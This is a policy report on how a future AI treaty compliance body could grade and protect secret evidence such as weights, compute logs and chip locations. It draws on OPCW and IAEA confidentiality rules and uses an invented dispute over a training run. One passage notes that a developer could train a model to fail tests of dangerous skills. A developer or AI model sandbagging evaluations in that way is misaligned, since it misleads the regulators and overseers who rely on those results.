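# Tiered access to secret AI information in a treaty compliance body

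## What an AI treaty body would need to know, and why it is secret

Some treaties have a compliance body, which gathers information and judges whether the parties keep their obligations. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) does this for the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Both see things their members would not make public, such as the inside of a working chemical plant, so both have rules about who may see what. Under such rules, generally called "tiered access", anyone can read some of the information, member governments can read more, and a few vetted people can read the rest if their task requires it.

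As of December 2026, no treaty limits how states or companies train advanced AI models, so no body exists to check compliance. But researchers have worked out in some detail what such a body might do, and secrecy is one of the first problems they encounter. The best evidence that a developer followed the rules is often the information it guards most closely, and giving an international body a copy creates another place where spies could steal it.

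### What the body would have to establish

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a report by Harack, Trager and colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, defines verification as any process by which member states can assess each other's compliance. Verification is meant to catch and deter breaches, and it also lets an honest party show that it is complying. States have sometimes refused to sign treaties without it. They did not agree to the Chemical Weapons Convention until negotiators had solved the verification problem, which took decades. The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification protocol, partly because the great powers thought a hidden violation was unlikely to threaten them seriously. Harack and colleagues expect states to want a good deal of certainty about compliance with an AI treaty, because so much military and economic power may depend on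 the technology.

The body produces findings, which are stated conclusions such as "the run exceeded the declared limit". The evidence for a finding might be logs, documents, samples, a copy of a model or a report from an intelligence service. What the body can find depends heavily on how the drafters worded the obligations. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how governance goals can become concrete, checkable claims. A limit on the size of a training run can be checked, but "develop AI responsibly" is too vague. A training run is the long computation that produces a model, and engineers measure its size by the total number of arithmetic operations. A treaty might also contain rules on the location and use of specialised AI chips, safety tests and their results, security against theft, and undeclared projects.

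Some of these are much easier to check than others. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, lists properties that a verifier could check now or soon, including the amount of computing power and its split between training and use, the location of the hardware, the origin of the training data, and adherence to a declared testing procedure. According to the brief, a model's inner workings are harder to check because techniques for reading them are not yet good enough to convince an outsider, and many properties of a model are hard even for its own developer to verify. The body would therefore have no firm way to measure compliance with a clause that forbade deceptive models, for example.

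Undeclared projects are hard to rule out for another reason. A state can prove that it has a capability by demonstrating it, but to prove that it lacks one it must accumulate many kinds of evidence, and a suspicious rival can always ask for more. In practice, according to Harack and colleagues, inspectors start from what a party has declared, look for omissions and inconsistencies, and count any input that exists in a known, finite quantity. If a country can account for 95% of its chips, a hidden project can use at most the other 5%, unless somebody is making chips in secret.

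### The dispute over State A's training run

This report uses an invented example throughout. A treaty requires its parties to declare each large training run and its size. State A declares a run of 10^25 operations. State B alleges that the run used 10^26 operations and that part of it took place at a military site.

Take a chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's H100 manages in 16-bit arithmetic. Chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that each delivers 35% of its rating, or 3.5 × 10^14 operations a second. A hundred days contain 8.64 million seconds, and in that time one chip gets through about 3.02 × 10^21 operations. The two claims then translate into hardware:

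- declared run: 10^25 ÷ (3.02 × 10^21) ≈ 3,300 chips for 100 days
- alleged run: 10^26 ÷ (3.02 × 10^21) ≈ 33,000 chips for 100 days

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) puts the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000. At that price, the chips State A has declared are worth about $100 million, and those State B alleges are worth about $1 billion.

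Inspectors could learn something from this alone. Suppose they count 3,300 chips at the declared site and confirm that the run lasted 100 days. Even with every chip running at full speed, the site could have performed at most about 2.9 × 10^25 operations, or 5.7 × 10^25 in 8-bit arithmetic, which such chips do about twice as fast. Either way, the declared site cannot account for State B's figure, and inspectors can establish this without copying a model or reading any training code.

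At the military site, the missing 9 × 10^25 operations would need about 30,000 chips for the same 100 days. Suppose State A admits to having that many there and says that they run existing software for the army. Counting chips no longer settles the question, because there are enough for the alleged run. The body has to know what the chips were computing. Harack and colleagues note that it is very difficult to distinguish kinds of workload using data on hardware use, even when nobody tries to hide anything. To clear itself, State A might have to reveal the daily work of a military computing centre to a body on which State B has a seat.

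### Who holds the information, and what it would cost to share

The evidence that could bear on such a dispute falls into several kinds, and they differ a good deal in what they can prove.

| Information | Compliance question it helps to answer | Who holds it | Cost of disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Which model is this, and what can it do? | The developer, sometimes also a cloud host | Whoever copies them can run the model without paying to train it |
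| Training code and methods | Did the developer use a forbidden technique? | The developer's research staff | Rivals get more capability from the same chips |
| Training data | Did the developer train on excluded material? | The developer and its data suppliers | Loss of trade secrets; exposure of personal or classified records |
| Compute logs | How large was the run, when, and on which chips? | The developer and the data-centre operator | Rivals learn the scale, schedule and efficiency of the work |
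| Evaluation results | Did the tests take place, and did the model cross a danger threshold? | The developer and outside testers | Attackers learn what the model can do and where its safeguards fail |
| Data-centre locations | Are the chips where the state said they were? | Operators, governments, chip suppliers | A target list for sabotage or cyberattack |
| Military uses | Is a covered run hiding among exempt work? | Armed forces and intelligence agencies | Rivals learn real capabilities and weak points |

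Weights, the numbers learned in training that make up a model, are the most damaging item to lose, because their owner cannot take them back from a thief. They are also of little use in the dispute over State A, because a file of weights shows how large the model is but not how many operations went into training it. The body could test what the model can do and guess the number from the results, but a clever training method can make a model from a small run perform like one from a large run.

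The logs are better evidence on that point, and more than one party may hold them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a scheme under which a developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company renting out the computing power would check the notification before granting access. The board favours checking computing power because large-scale AI work requires it and because it is physical, measurable and hard to hide. One company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Data and algorithms lack these properties, and anyone can copy them.

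The faster training methods improve, the more the body would need to see beyond the logs. Harack and colleagues assume, as a deliberately pessimistic premise, that rapid progress in algorithms may drastically raise what a given amount of computing power can achieve. If that happens, a limit on operations will become less effective over time, and drafters will want rules on the methods themselves. Inspectors would then have to read training code, which companies have good commercial reasons to keep secret.

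A developer that knows the test questions in advance can train its model to pass them, or to fail the ones about dangerous skills, so the body and the developer may each have secrets to keep from the other. If the treaty requires developers to protect model weights against theft, the natural way to prove compliance is to describe the security measures in detail, but that description would also help a thief.

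Some people think disclosure would do less harm than is usually estimated. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* calls for frontier companies to go back to publishing general information on how computing power, data and model architecture relate to capability. It argues that this would hardly change the balance between the United States and China, because most or all leading companies in both countries probably understand such metrics already. This seems plausible for industry-wide figures, but it doesn't apply to model weights or the logs of a particular military cluster, and a compliance body would want both.

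### The transparency-security tradeoff

The inspections a state must allow to prove its compliance may also show a rival what to steal or where to strike. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff. They cite *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), in which the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this tradeoff is the main obstacle to agreements limiting arms.

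How severe the tradeoff is depends largely on what an inspector learns beyond the point at issue. After the 1991 Gulf War, Saddam Hussein obstructed the UN Special Commission's inspectors, who were looking for prohibited weapons, because he feared that they would expose the apparatus that kept him in power and that foreign governments would use the knowledge to attack him. On that account, the secret he was protecting lay outside the inspectors' mandate. A compliance body should therefore not treat a state's refusal to admit inspectors as proof of a breach, since State A might well keep them out of its military site whether or not a forbidden run took place there.

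The Biological Weapons Convention lacks a verification protocol partly because of the same difficulty. Offensive and defensive work in biology look so alike that effective inspection would have meant collecting information on the civilian biotechnology industry, including trade secrets. AI is similar in that the same chips in the same data center can run a chatbot in the morning and a targeting system in the afternoon.

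An inspection gives away less if rivals already know some of what it would reveal, and nothing if their intelligence services have already discovered all of it. Some arms agreements came close to this condition. Under the naval treaties of the early twentieth century and some nuclear treaties of the Cold War, states could see enough of each other's forces on their own to make the deal workable. Computation is harder to observe, because a satellite can photograph a data centre but not what it is computing. Other states have no reliable way to learn this without the owner's cooperation, which is why Harack and colleagues put most of their hopes in arrangements in which the inspected party takes part.

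The location of AI chips is a good test of how much room there is for compromise between verification and secrecy. An inspector who knows where every chip should be can go and count them, but armed forces that regard those chips as part of their strength will not want anyone to have the list. Even without a war, the list would help an enemy plan a cyberattack. The UN Scientific Advisory Board also considers the tradeoff most acute where basic facts such as location or computing capacity could reveal something more important. Harack and colleagues think that special hardware could monitor the chips strictly on site without revealing where the site is. They expect businesses to mind disclosing locations much less than armies do, so a treaty could treat the two differently.

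They judge that rules on what data centres compute can't be verified today, but could be after about five years of serious effort. Even then, they expect only limited verification for AI-enabled weapons. The forecast deserves some weight because they deliberately made several pessimistic assumptions. But it depends on equipment that engineers have not yet built and rival governments do not yet trust, and State B's complaint concerns the kind of site where trust is scarcest.

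### Where things stand in December 2026

Governments have signed several AI documents in 2026, but none sets up a body that could hear State B's complaint. On 16 July, representatives of 29 countries, including China, signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, headquartered there. China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026) lists the organization's purposes as promoting international cooperation and global governance and steering AI in a beneficial, safe and equitable direction. The article reports no inspection powers.

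The United States and China have begun talks on AI, which Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* traces to the summit of Presidents Trump and Xi in Beijing in May 2026. It warns that rivalry over chips and military applications leaves the talks open to worries about access, verification and security. In September the two presidents agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and on a regular dialogue. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Stephen Wu, founder of the investment fund Carthage Capital, asked whether the text defines an "incident" and who is on each end of the channel. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, speaking about the talks in general, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

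In early November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue aimed to exchange good practice in testing models before release and to have each country alert the other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, he announced that both had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement, so for now it rests on Bessent's account ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's word for AI). A promise about military decisions would be among the hardest to verify. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed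 to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

A wider group met in France. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), dated 9 November, lists verification among the areas where participants want immediate results, alongside transparency, incident reporting and risk management. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the governments of Canada, France, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain endorsed it, along with ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. The companies agreed to allow some independent testing and to give early warnings. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

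The signatories also plan a public repository of non-sensitive information about AI risk assessments, in a standard format that would let readers compare models. Global News, which reported the plan, quoted Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law and technology scholar at the University of Ottawa, who did not object to the text but reasonably doubted that it would work without regulators to follow it up. The repository is still the closest any group of governments has come to proposing a public tier of AI information. But it would leave out anything a developer considers sensitive, which would surely include the log that could settle State A's case.

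Detailed treaty language has so far come from outside government. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival, have written a full draft agreement meant to halt progress towards it. A coalition led by the United States and China would govern through an Executive Council, at first with only those two as members, while a technical body coordinated restrictions and verification. The draft bans training runs above a threshold of, for example, 10^24 operations, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leaves smaller ones unrestricted. State A would be in breach on its own declaration, since even 10^25 is ten times the ceiling.

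To enforce the thresholds, coalition members would locate existing chips, track new ones, and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. Under the assumptions used above for State A, 16 such chips would need about three weeks to reach 10^22 operations and more than five years to reach 10^24, so the limit leaves small laboratories some freedom but no room for a large secret run. Inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to monitored chips. The drafters hope that tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips will later make some visits unnecessary.

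The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms could undermine a limit on operations. Inspectors would check that medium-sized runs use only approved methods, which would require looking at how developers train their models. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden research, few enough for interviews and whistleblower programmes to be useful.

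They concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist, and that advances in AI could make their scheme less effective before it does. Their plan for finding chips relies on mandatory reporting, power consumption, supply-chain records, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections, but also on national intelligence agencies. It also protects the right of the United States and China to verify compliance by their own means. Much of the evidence would therefore first be held by these agencies, which rarely share anything without conditions.

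## The case for a body that keeps secrets

Intelligence agencies set conditions on sharing what they know because a public accusation often tells the accused how somebody found out. During the wars in the former Yugoslavia, Germany released drone photographs of mass graves. Serbian leaders learned from them which graves had been found, and went back to destroy those graves and scatter the evidence. The political scientists Carnegie and Carson use the episode in *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020) to introduce their argument that an international organisation will learn more and enforce its rules better if it keeps sensitive information secret. Scholars have mostly, by contrast, valued these organisations for spreading information to all their members.

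### The disclosure dilemma

A government or company that knows something about a breach must decide whether to disclose it. Carnegie and Carson call information sensitive if releasing it widely would let others change their behaviour in ways that hurt whoever released it. They call that harm the adaptation cost. The incrimination benefit is the gain from proving a rival's breach or clearing one's own name. A government keeps quiet if it has nothing to gain from disclosure and publishes if it has nothing to lose. When it has both something to gain and something to lose, it faces the disclosure dilemma and usually stays silent.

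In 1978 the United States had clear signs that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons programme. American officials recognised that publishing them would help other countries to act, but withheld them. During the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis, Washington did publish its photographs of Soviet missiles, which won President Kennedy support at home and put pressure on Moscow. The following year, an internal assessment concluded that these disclosures had impaired American intelligence collection.

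Commercial secrets raise a similar problem. In a dispute over shipbuilding, South Korea refused to disclose its firms' input costs because competitors could have used them. The costs were essential to the case, so the European Union could not tell whether South Korea was protecting its shipbuilders or hiding a breach. If State A refused to hand over the logs of its military cluster, State B would have the same doubt.

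Carnegie and Carson think that publishing a conclusion without the details behind it usually fails. Others often need those details to check the claim or act on it, and a bare assertion persuades few people because a government that accuses a rival has a motive to exaggerate. Showing the raw material only to close allies doesn't help much either. On the IAEA's Board of Governors, for example, the United States might trust only Britain and Australia with its intelligence on a suspected weapons programme, but need the votes of Ghana and Estonia.

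### What a confidential body adds

If a government has secret evidence of a violation, a body that can keep secrets gives it an option besides publishing the evidence or staying silent. Suppose State B's allegation comes from an engineer who works at State A's military site. State B briefs a few officials of the compliance body, who lock the report away. Analysts then compare it with other evidence, such as records of power consumption and chip purchases. If that evidence supports the report, the body asks to inspect a particular building, and it can publish what its inspectors find there without mentioning the engineer.

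This works only if the officials can keep the report safe and other governments trust them to judge it fairly, because nobody outside can check. According to Carnegie and Carson, it helps if the body has a record of confirming tips from several sources and rejecting faulty ones, and if it takes care over the nationalities of its staff.

A government shares information when it expects the benefit to outweigh the harm, so a body that reduces the expected harm will receive more even if it occasionally leaks. In Carnegie and Carson's interviews, officials described their organisations' protections as broadly reliable. Small, specialised bodies that show sensitive files to a few named staff seem to do better than large, general ones, which is a reason to set up an AI body as a separate organisation rather than as a UN office. Being small and specialised is not enough, though. The UN inspectors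 in Iraq were also a specialised body, and Saddam Hussein still expected their findings to reach hostile governments.

Governments rarely give a compliance body the power to collect secrets itself, partly because they fear it would one day use that power against them. A body without territory also has little means of forcing a company to disclose its records. It therefore depends on what others choose to hand over.

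Carnegie and Carson give another reason for discretion in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*. They argue that publicising violations can weaken international rules, because it raises the known rate of cheating and makes each breach look more threatening to other states. This seems relevant to AI. If State B announced that State A was secretly training a model ten times larger than declared, other governments might decide that they had to do the same. A confidential complaint would give the body time to resolve the matter first. It would also let the body hide a breach for the sake of diplomatic calm, and Carnegie and Carson's argument does not solve that problem.

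### The evidence from existing organisations

Carnegie and Carson collected data on 106 international organisations and found that almost half have some process for keeping sensitive information confidential. The International Monetary Fund, for instance, sorts sensitive banking documents into three tiers. Carnegie and Carson (2020) call such protections "surprisingly common" in *Sensitive Information in Global Governance*, their chapter on this sample. The figure suggests that governments want these systems, including in organisations that have otherwise become more open. It doesn't show whether the systems improve compliance, since an organisation might adopt one for show or never receive anything worth protecting.

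For that they turn to four fields, comparing organisations before and after a change in how well they could protect information.

| Organisation | Measure of information shared | Measure of results | Reported change with stronger protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Intelligence disclosures by states | Suspected nuclear facilities | More sharing, fewer suspected facilities |
| World Trade Organization (WTO) | Redactions in dispute documents | Trade in industries where secrets matter | More sharing, more trade |
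| International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID) | Redactions in published panel reports | Foreign direct investment | More sharing, more investment |
| Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia | Intelligence disclosures by states | Arrests and indictments | More sharing, indictments of top leaders |

The nuclear case is closest to an AI treaty. Until the early 1990s the IAEA mainly verified what its members declared. The discovery of Iraq's clandestine weapons programme pushed it to accept intelligence from members about one another, according to *Briefly Noted* (2021), a review of the book in Ethics & International Affairs. The agency could then use American intelligence to insist on visiting additional sites in Iran. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), the article that preceded the book, combines new data on intelligence disclosures to the IAEA with an analysis of every known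 case of nuclear proliferation. It concludes that stronger protection of shared intelligence led to more sharing and fewer suspected facilities.

The book's nuclear chapter follows only 14 countries, and eight of those histories end by 1991, about when the IAEA changed its practice. Evidence from the later period therefore comes from Iran, Israel, Libya, North Korea, Pakistan and Syria. The end of the Cold War also complicates the comparison. Carnegie and Carson say that it created the political space for reform at the agency, but it probably also changed some governments' reasons for wanting a bomb, so the number of suspected facilities could have fallen without any reform.

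Secret sharing is also hard to count. Researchers can record only the disclosures that later became known, and a fall in suspected facilities might partly reflect better concealment. With so few countries, the result suggests the direction of the effect but cannot support an estimate of how much extra intelligence a more secure AI body would receive.

Carnegie and Carson (2020), in *International Trade*, report that WTO reforms to protect business secrets led governments to provide more of them and increased trade in the industries concerned. They tracked redactions, the passages blacked out of dispute documents, reasoning that a government can black out only what it has already handed over. But if better rules also encourage lawyers to mark more pages as confidential, redactions will rise even when the panel learns nothing new.

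Another difficulty is that, according to Cook (2018) in *Confidentiality and Transparency in the WTO's Party-Centric Dispute Settlement System*, the disputing parties' choices strongly influence whether a panel adopts extra procedures for business secrets. Governments with many secrets at stake are presumably the most likely to ask for those procedures, so some of the difference between disputes with and without them would exist anyway.

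The investment results are harder to interpret. Carnegie and Carson (2020), in *Foreign Direct Investment*, report that reforms to safeguard information at ICSID, the World Bank's arbitration centre, led to more information being provided and boosted investment. Their 2018 draft of the book's theory chapter instead describes leaks and a legitimacy crisis weakening the confidentiality system of an investment arbitration body. Both accounts can be true of different periods. But companies decide where to invest mainly on other grounds, and an arbitration centre's handling of documents is only distantly related to those decisions.

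The four fields make it fairly believable that protecting information leads people to share more of it, because the same pattern appears with spies and with shipbuilders and the motive is easy to understand. It is harder to show that the additional information improves compliance, because compliance has many other causes. People who work on verification would probably accept at least the first claim. Acton (2014) writes in *International Verification and Intelligence* that intelligence sharing carries risks for both intelligence agencies and verification bodies but is ultimately critical to verifying arms control agreements.

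### Does the argument carry over to AI?

AI companies hold much of the evidence, and their interests may differ from their government's. In the trade disputes, a government and its firms usually wanted the same outcome. When Brazil accused Canada in 1998 of subsidising its aircraft industry, information that cleared Canada would also have helped the manufacturers, though the Canadian government still withheld much of it. An AI developer might also want to clear its name. But if a treaty called for routine reports on its training runs, the developer would bear the risk of a leak while its government got the diplomatic benefit. The developer would have reason to send as little as it could, however well the body protected the information, and its government would have to compel it by law.

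Confidentiality would help more with companies that know about somebody else's breach. A cloud provider that noticed an undeclared training run on its chips would risk losing customers if it reported one of them publicly. It might tell a body that promised to keep its name secret.

Theft is a more serious problem for AI than for most of the secrets that Carnegie and Carson studied. One official told them that member states expect a few governments known for cyber espionage to get into some of his organisation's systems. Members use them anyway because the systems still keep out most other governments. That is reasonable if the harm from a leak grows with the number of readers, but less so if nearly all the harm comes from one capable rival.

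Suppose, using invented numbers, that State B values proving State A's breach at 50. It estimates that it would suffer a harm of 90 from exposing its evidence to State A and 10 from exposing it to everyone else.

- If State B publishes, the cost is 90 + 10 = 100, so it stays silent.
- If it tells a body that State A's hackers are certain to penetrate, and everyone else has a 10% chance of learning the secret, the expected cost is 90 + 1 = 91. It still stays silent.
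- If better security cuts State A's chance of getting in to 20%, the expected cost is 18 + 1 = 19, and State B shares.

An AI body's confidentiality rules would therefore make little difference to the states that matter most unless it could keep out the world's most capable intelligence services. Those states are also the best placed to use what they stole. A thief who copies model weights can run the model the same day if he has the chips, whereas a shipbuilder who learns a competitor's costs still has to build cheaper ships. So Carnegie and Carson's argument is a good one for sharing tips, logs and documents with the body, but a much weaker one for giving it weights.

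They also note that firms are less concerned about disclosing old information. This may help in AI, where training methods quickly become outdated and a competitor may learn little from the logs of a two-year-old run. But a body that received only old logs could not stop a run in progress.

### Who steers the body

Confidential intelligence can steer a body that depends on it. A government will normally pass on secrets that incriminate its rivals and withhold those that incriminate itself or its friends. Carnegie and Carson compare this selective sharing to turning a spigot on and off, and they regard it as a subtle form of power over what the organisation examines. The United States shares more intelligence with the IAEA than any other country. As a result, according to Ethics & International Affairs, the agency has looked harder at countries such as Iran than at American allies such as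 Pakistan. The comparison is not quite fair, since Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the agency has less authority there. Still, the suspicion has done damage. In *IAEA Safeguards Under Pressure* (Gevorgyan 2026), former IAEA official Tariq Rauf says the agency's approach gradually became politicised as it came to rely, to some extent, on intelligence from certain states. Poor communication made matters worse. Hibbs (2012) complained in *Intel Inside* that specialists had spent a decade changing the safeguards system without explaining it to the outside world, including the IAEA's own members.

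In their 2018 draft, Carnegie and Carson reply that a body's reputation depends on how fairly it analyses the information it receives. Clear procedures and technical skill can demonstrate that fairness even when most tips come from one side, and the body can reject tips it finds unconvincing. For example, Israel supplied the IAEA with the Iranian nuclear archive that its agents obtained in 2018, but could not dictate the agency's conclusion. Critics attacked the agency's handling of the documents, and Fitzpatrick (2019), in *The IAEA's Diligent Investigation of Iran's 'Atomic Archive'*, answered that it had a duty to investigate thoroughly and impartially.

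This reply is convincing about false accusations but much less so about omissions. A body can judge every tip fairly and still examine only one side's breaches. Carnegie and Carson add that outsiders seldom know who supplied what, which helps protect the body's credibility. If so, that credibility depends on outsiders not seeing the imbalance, and a single leak showing that nine tips in ten came from one country could destroy it.

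In AI, the two largest suppliers of intelligence might well be the two main suspects. At the IAEA, by contrast, the United States was a recognised nuclear-weapon state and so was exempt from most of the rules its intelligence helped to enforce. The WTO is a closer parallel on this point. In the dispute between Boeing and Airbus, which Carnegie and Carson treat as the turning point for confidentiality there, the United States and the European Union accused each other, and both had company secrets to protect. An AI body that received American intelligence about China and Chinese intelligence about the United States would at least learn about both countries.

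A compliance body that relied on tips from the United States and China would hear less about other countries than about those two. Washington would have little reason to report a breach by a laboratory in an allied country, and Beijing would have little reason to report one in a country friendly to it. Each might keep quiet about a practice that both relied on. If the two also controlled the body, as they would at first under Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, smaller members could not find out what it had not looked into. The body could reduce the problem by choosing some inspections at random and by publishing yearly totals of the tips it received and rejected. However, random inspections would need access that no government has yet offered, and if only two countries were sending tips, even the totals could reveal something about the country that supplied them.

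## How information is graded from public to need-to-know

Even a yearly total of tips may reveal too much to publish, so a compliance body needs rules on what to protect and from whom. The OPCW has published detailed rules in its Policy on Confidentiality (OPCW, 2017), which member states adopted in 1997 and have amended since. The policy's outline comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*.

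### What counts as confidential

A member state can designate information as confidential if it supplied the information and the information concerns it. The Director-General, who heads the organisation's staff, can also treat an item as confidential if there is reason to expect that disclosure would damage the state concerned or the working of the treaty. The Director-General has to weigh four factors:

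- the damage that disclosure could do to a state, a company, an individual, the treaty or the OPCW
- the particular advantage that disclosure could give to some person, company or state
- the needs of effective verification
- the benefit of spreading general information about how the treaty works, which helps people to accept it and believe in it

Once an item is confidential, only the damage and the advantage that could result from its disclosure determine how high its level should be. A state does not have to consider any of the factors when it designates its own information, so State A could mark an electricity bill confidential without giving a reason.

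Under the policy, a designation "shall not be used by a State Party to conceal non-compliance". A state must still show that it is complying, and it cannot stop the OPCW from passing on whatever the treaty entitles other members to see. It also cannot keep an item out of an inspection's preliminary findings if the inspectors, after full consultation, maintain that the item is relevant. If State A gave its training log the highest mark, inspectors working under these rules could still rely on the log. But they couldn't remove the mark, even if they thought State A had chosen it in bad faith, because any change needs State A's written consent.

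### The OPCW's three levels

Each level has a harm test, which is a statement of how much damage unauthorised disclosure would do.

| Level | Harm test | Typical contents |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Disclosure would be prejudicial to the treaty, a state, a firm or an individual | General reports on verification; routine confidential letters; internal working papers |
| Protected | Disclosure may cause them substantial damage | Unpublished details of production processes; inspection plans and reports; agreements with particular facilities |
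| Highly Protected | Disclosure would cause them serious damage, including to national security or commercial secrecy | Samples and their analysis; site plans and photographs; process diagrams; detailed lists of customers |

These tests leave a lot to judgement. A state may place its annual declarations in any of the three levels, depending on how sensitive it considers them, so two members can mark the same kind of document differently.

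According to OPCW (2008), a guide for national officials, staff strictly control even unclassified information from member states, which ranks below the Restricted level, and release it only with the consent of the state that sent it. The Director-General may publish general information about how the treaty is working and facts about the organisation. Information about a particular state can be released only if it is unclassified and that state has agreed.

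The OPCW expressly rules out access by rank or status, for both its staff and its governing organs, so clearance for the top level does not entitle a person to see everything beneath it. An item's level determines how people store, copy and transport it. Who may read it depends on need-to-know, meaning that a person sees an item only if a task requires it. Every member government receives the others' declarations, even those marked Highly Protected, because under the treaty each is assumed to need them to be sure that the others are complying. A memo at the lower Restricted level might never leave one office. The Director-General settles any doubt about who needs to know.

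### Who controls the grade

Under the policy, the state that supplies an item decides its grade and must agree to its release, an arrangement intelligence officials call originator control. OPCW staff also carry the state's mark over into documents they write using the information. If a state sends something that looks sensitive but has no mark, the Director-General gives it a provisional one and consults the state. Inspectors who find unmarked sensitive information on site treat it as Highly Protected until the state tells them otherwise.

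Originator control encourages states to share information, for the reasons that Carnegie and Carson give. But the OPCW designed its rules mainly for states reporting on themselves, and they fit tips about other states badly. The treaty's annex allows the organisation to release any information with the express consent of the state to which it refers. Read literally, that would let State A agree to publish State B's tip about it and expose State B's engineer. The OPCW policy partly guards against this by also requiring the written consent of a state that supplied confidential information. An AI treaty whose compliance body expected to depend on tips should explicitly give the supplier control over a tip, and give the state under suspicion no say in how the body grades it.

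### Holding less in the first place

A thief cannot steal from the body what it never collected. The OPCW uses three devices to limit what it holds.

One option is to keep the most sensitive records at the facility they describe. Photographs, plans and process diagrams that inspectors need only for that facility can be locked up there and read during visits. Since these papers never reach headquarters, staff there don't classify them, but inspectors must treat them as Highly Protected while using them. Similarly, the IAEA's standard agreement with members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which appears in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), lets a state ask inspectors to examine especially sensitive design information on the state's own premises, provided that it remains available for re-examination.

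Because State A keeps its own logs, it could edit them between visits. To detect this, the body could take a cryptographic commitment on the first day, which is a short fingerprint of the file that reveals nothing about the contents but stops matching if anyone changes them. The fingerprint can't prove that the file was accurate to begin with. Analysts at headquarters would also have to work from inspectors' notes and could not go back to the log when they had new questions.

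The second safeguard is a ban on recording sensitive information that has nothing to do with compliance. OPCW inspectors who see such information by accident may not write it down or pass it on, even to colleagues on the team. The rule also covers physical traces, since dust on a sleeve could show what a plant makes. Inspectors may have to clean their equipment, change their clothes or leave personal belongings outside, and as a last resort they leave equipment behind. In a data centre, the equivalent would be the project and user names in a log where only the number of operations is relevant to compliance. The operator could remove the other columns before inspectors opened the file, if the inspectors could check that nothing else had changed.

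Inspectors can't always tell at the time which details are relevant. A project name that means nothing to an inspector in March may match a tip that arrives in June, when the inspector can only rely on memory. Shortening the list of details they may not record would reduce this risk but make states more reluctant to admit inspectors.

The third device is to file information under a code so that a stolen document doesn't name the facility it describes. The annex requires this as far as effective verification allows. A code would protect an ordinary chemical plant better than a large AI cluster. If a file lists 30,000 chips at "Site 14", and each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the cooling, the site needs about 42 megawatts. Few buildings use that much electricity, and a foreign intelligence service may already have a list of them. A coded file would also have to leave out the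 cluster's size or give it only as a range.

### How the IAEA does it

The IAEA's basic rule is stricter than the OPCW's. Its statute forbids staff to disclose industrial secrets or other confidential information that they learn through their work. Iran's ambassador quoted this provision in a letter of complaint, reproduced in *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021). The standard safeguards agreement in the collection by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies forbids the agency to give information to any state, organisation or person, with two main exceptions. The Board of Governors and agency staff may have specific information to the extent that their work requires it. The Board may also publish summaries about nuclear material if the states directly concerned agree. Unlike OPCW members, ordinary IAEA members have no general right to see one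 another's declarations.

According to Iran's letter to the IAEA, a state may ask the agency to label a document "safeguards confidential", and the agency may not remove that label without the state's consent. The letter attributes these rules to two papers that set out the agency's regime for protecting information, the first of which the Board endorsed in March 1997. The regime became more urgent because the agency was about to gain much wider access under the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors look for undeclared nuclear activities.

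The agency must tell each state about its own case, reporting its activities under the protocol within 60 days, the results of any inquiry into inconsistencies within 30 days of establishing them, and its conclusions every year, according to Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck (2010), in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional*. The Board receives an annual overview, such as the IAEA's *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2018* (2019). The report's cover is marked "Restricted Distribution" and "For official use only", though the developments listed first are mostly counts, such as how many states had brought new agreements into force.

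Figures of this kind reach the public. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports the number of states and names some that had changed their agreements, including Fiji and Oman. FDD (2017), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, objected that even the restricted report had become less informative. The report no longer showed whether inspectors had met their minimum goals for quantity and timeliness at each facility and in each state, which made it difficult to see how the agency reached its overall conclusions. The paper argued that the agency could explain more without giving up confidentiality.

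Iran complained that the IAEA disclosed too much. In a letter to the agency, it objected that reports gave quantities of nuclear material in grams and described the construction of facilities, when Iran had agreed to the publication of only much rougher totals and a list of sites. It also complained that the media obtained reports before Board meetings, and that more than 1,000 people had accounts on GovAtom, the website where member governments read agency documents. Iran wanted the agency to mark every report about Iran confidential and to publish none without its consent.

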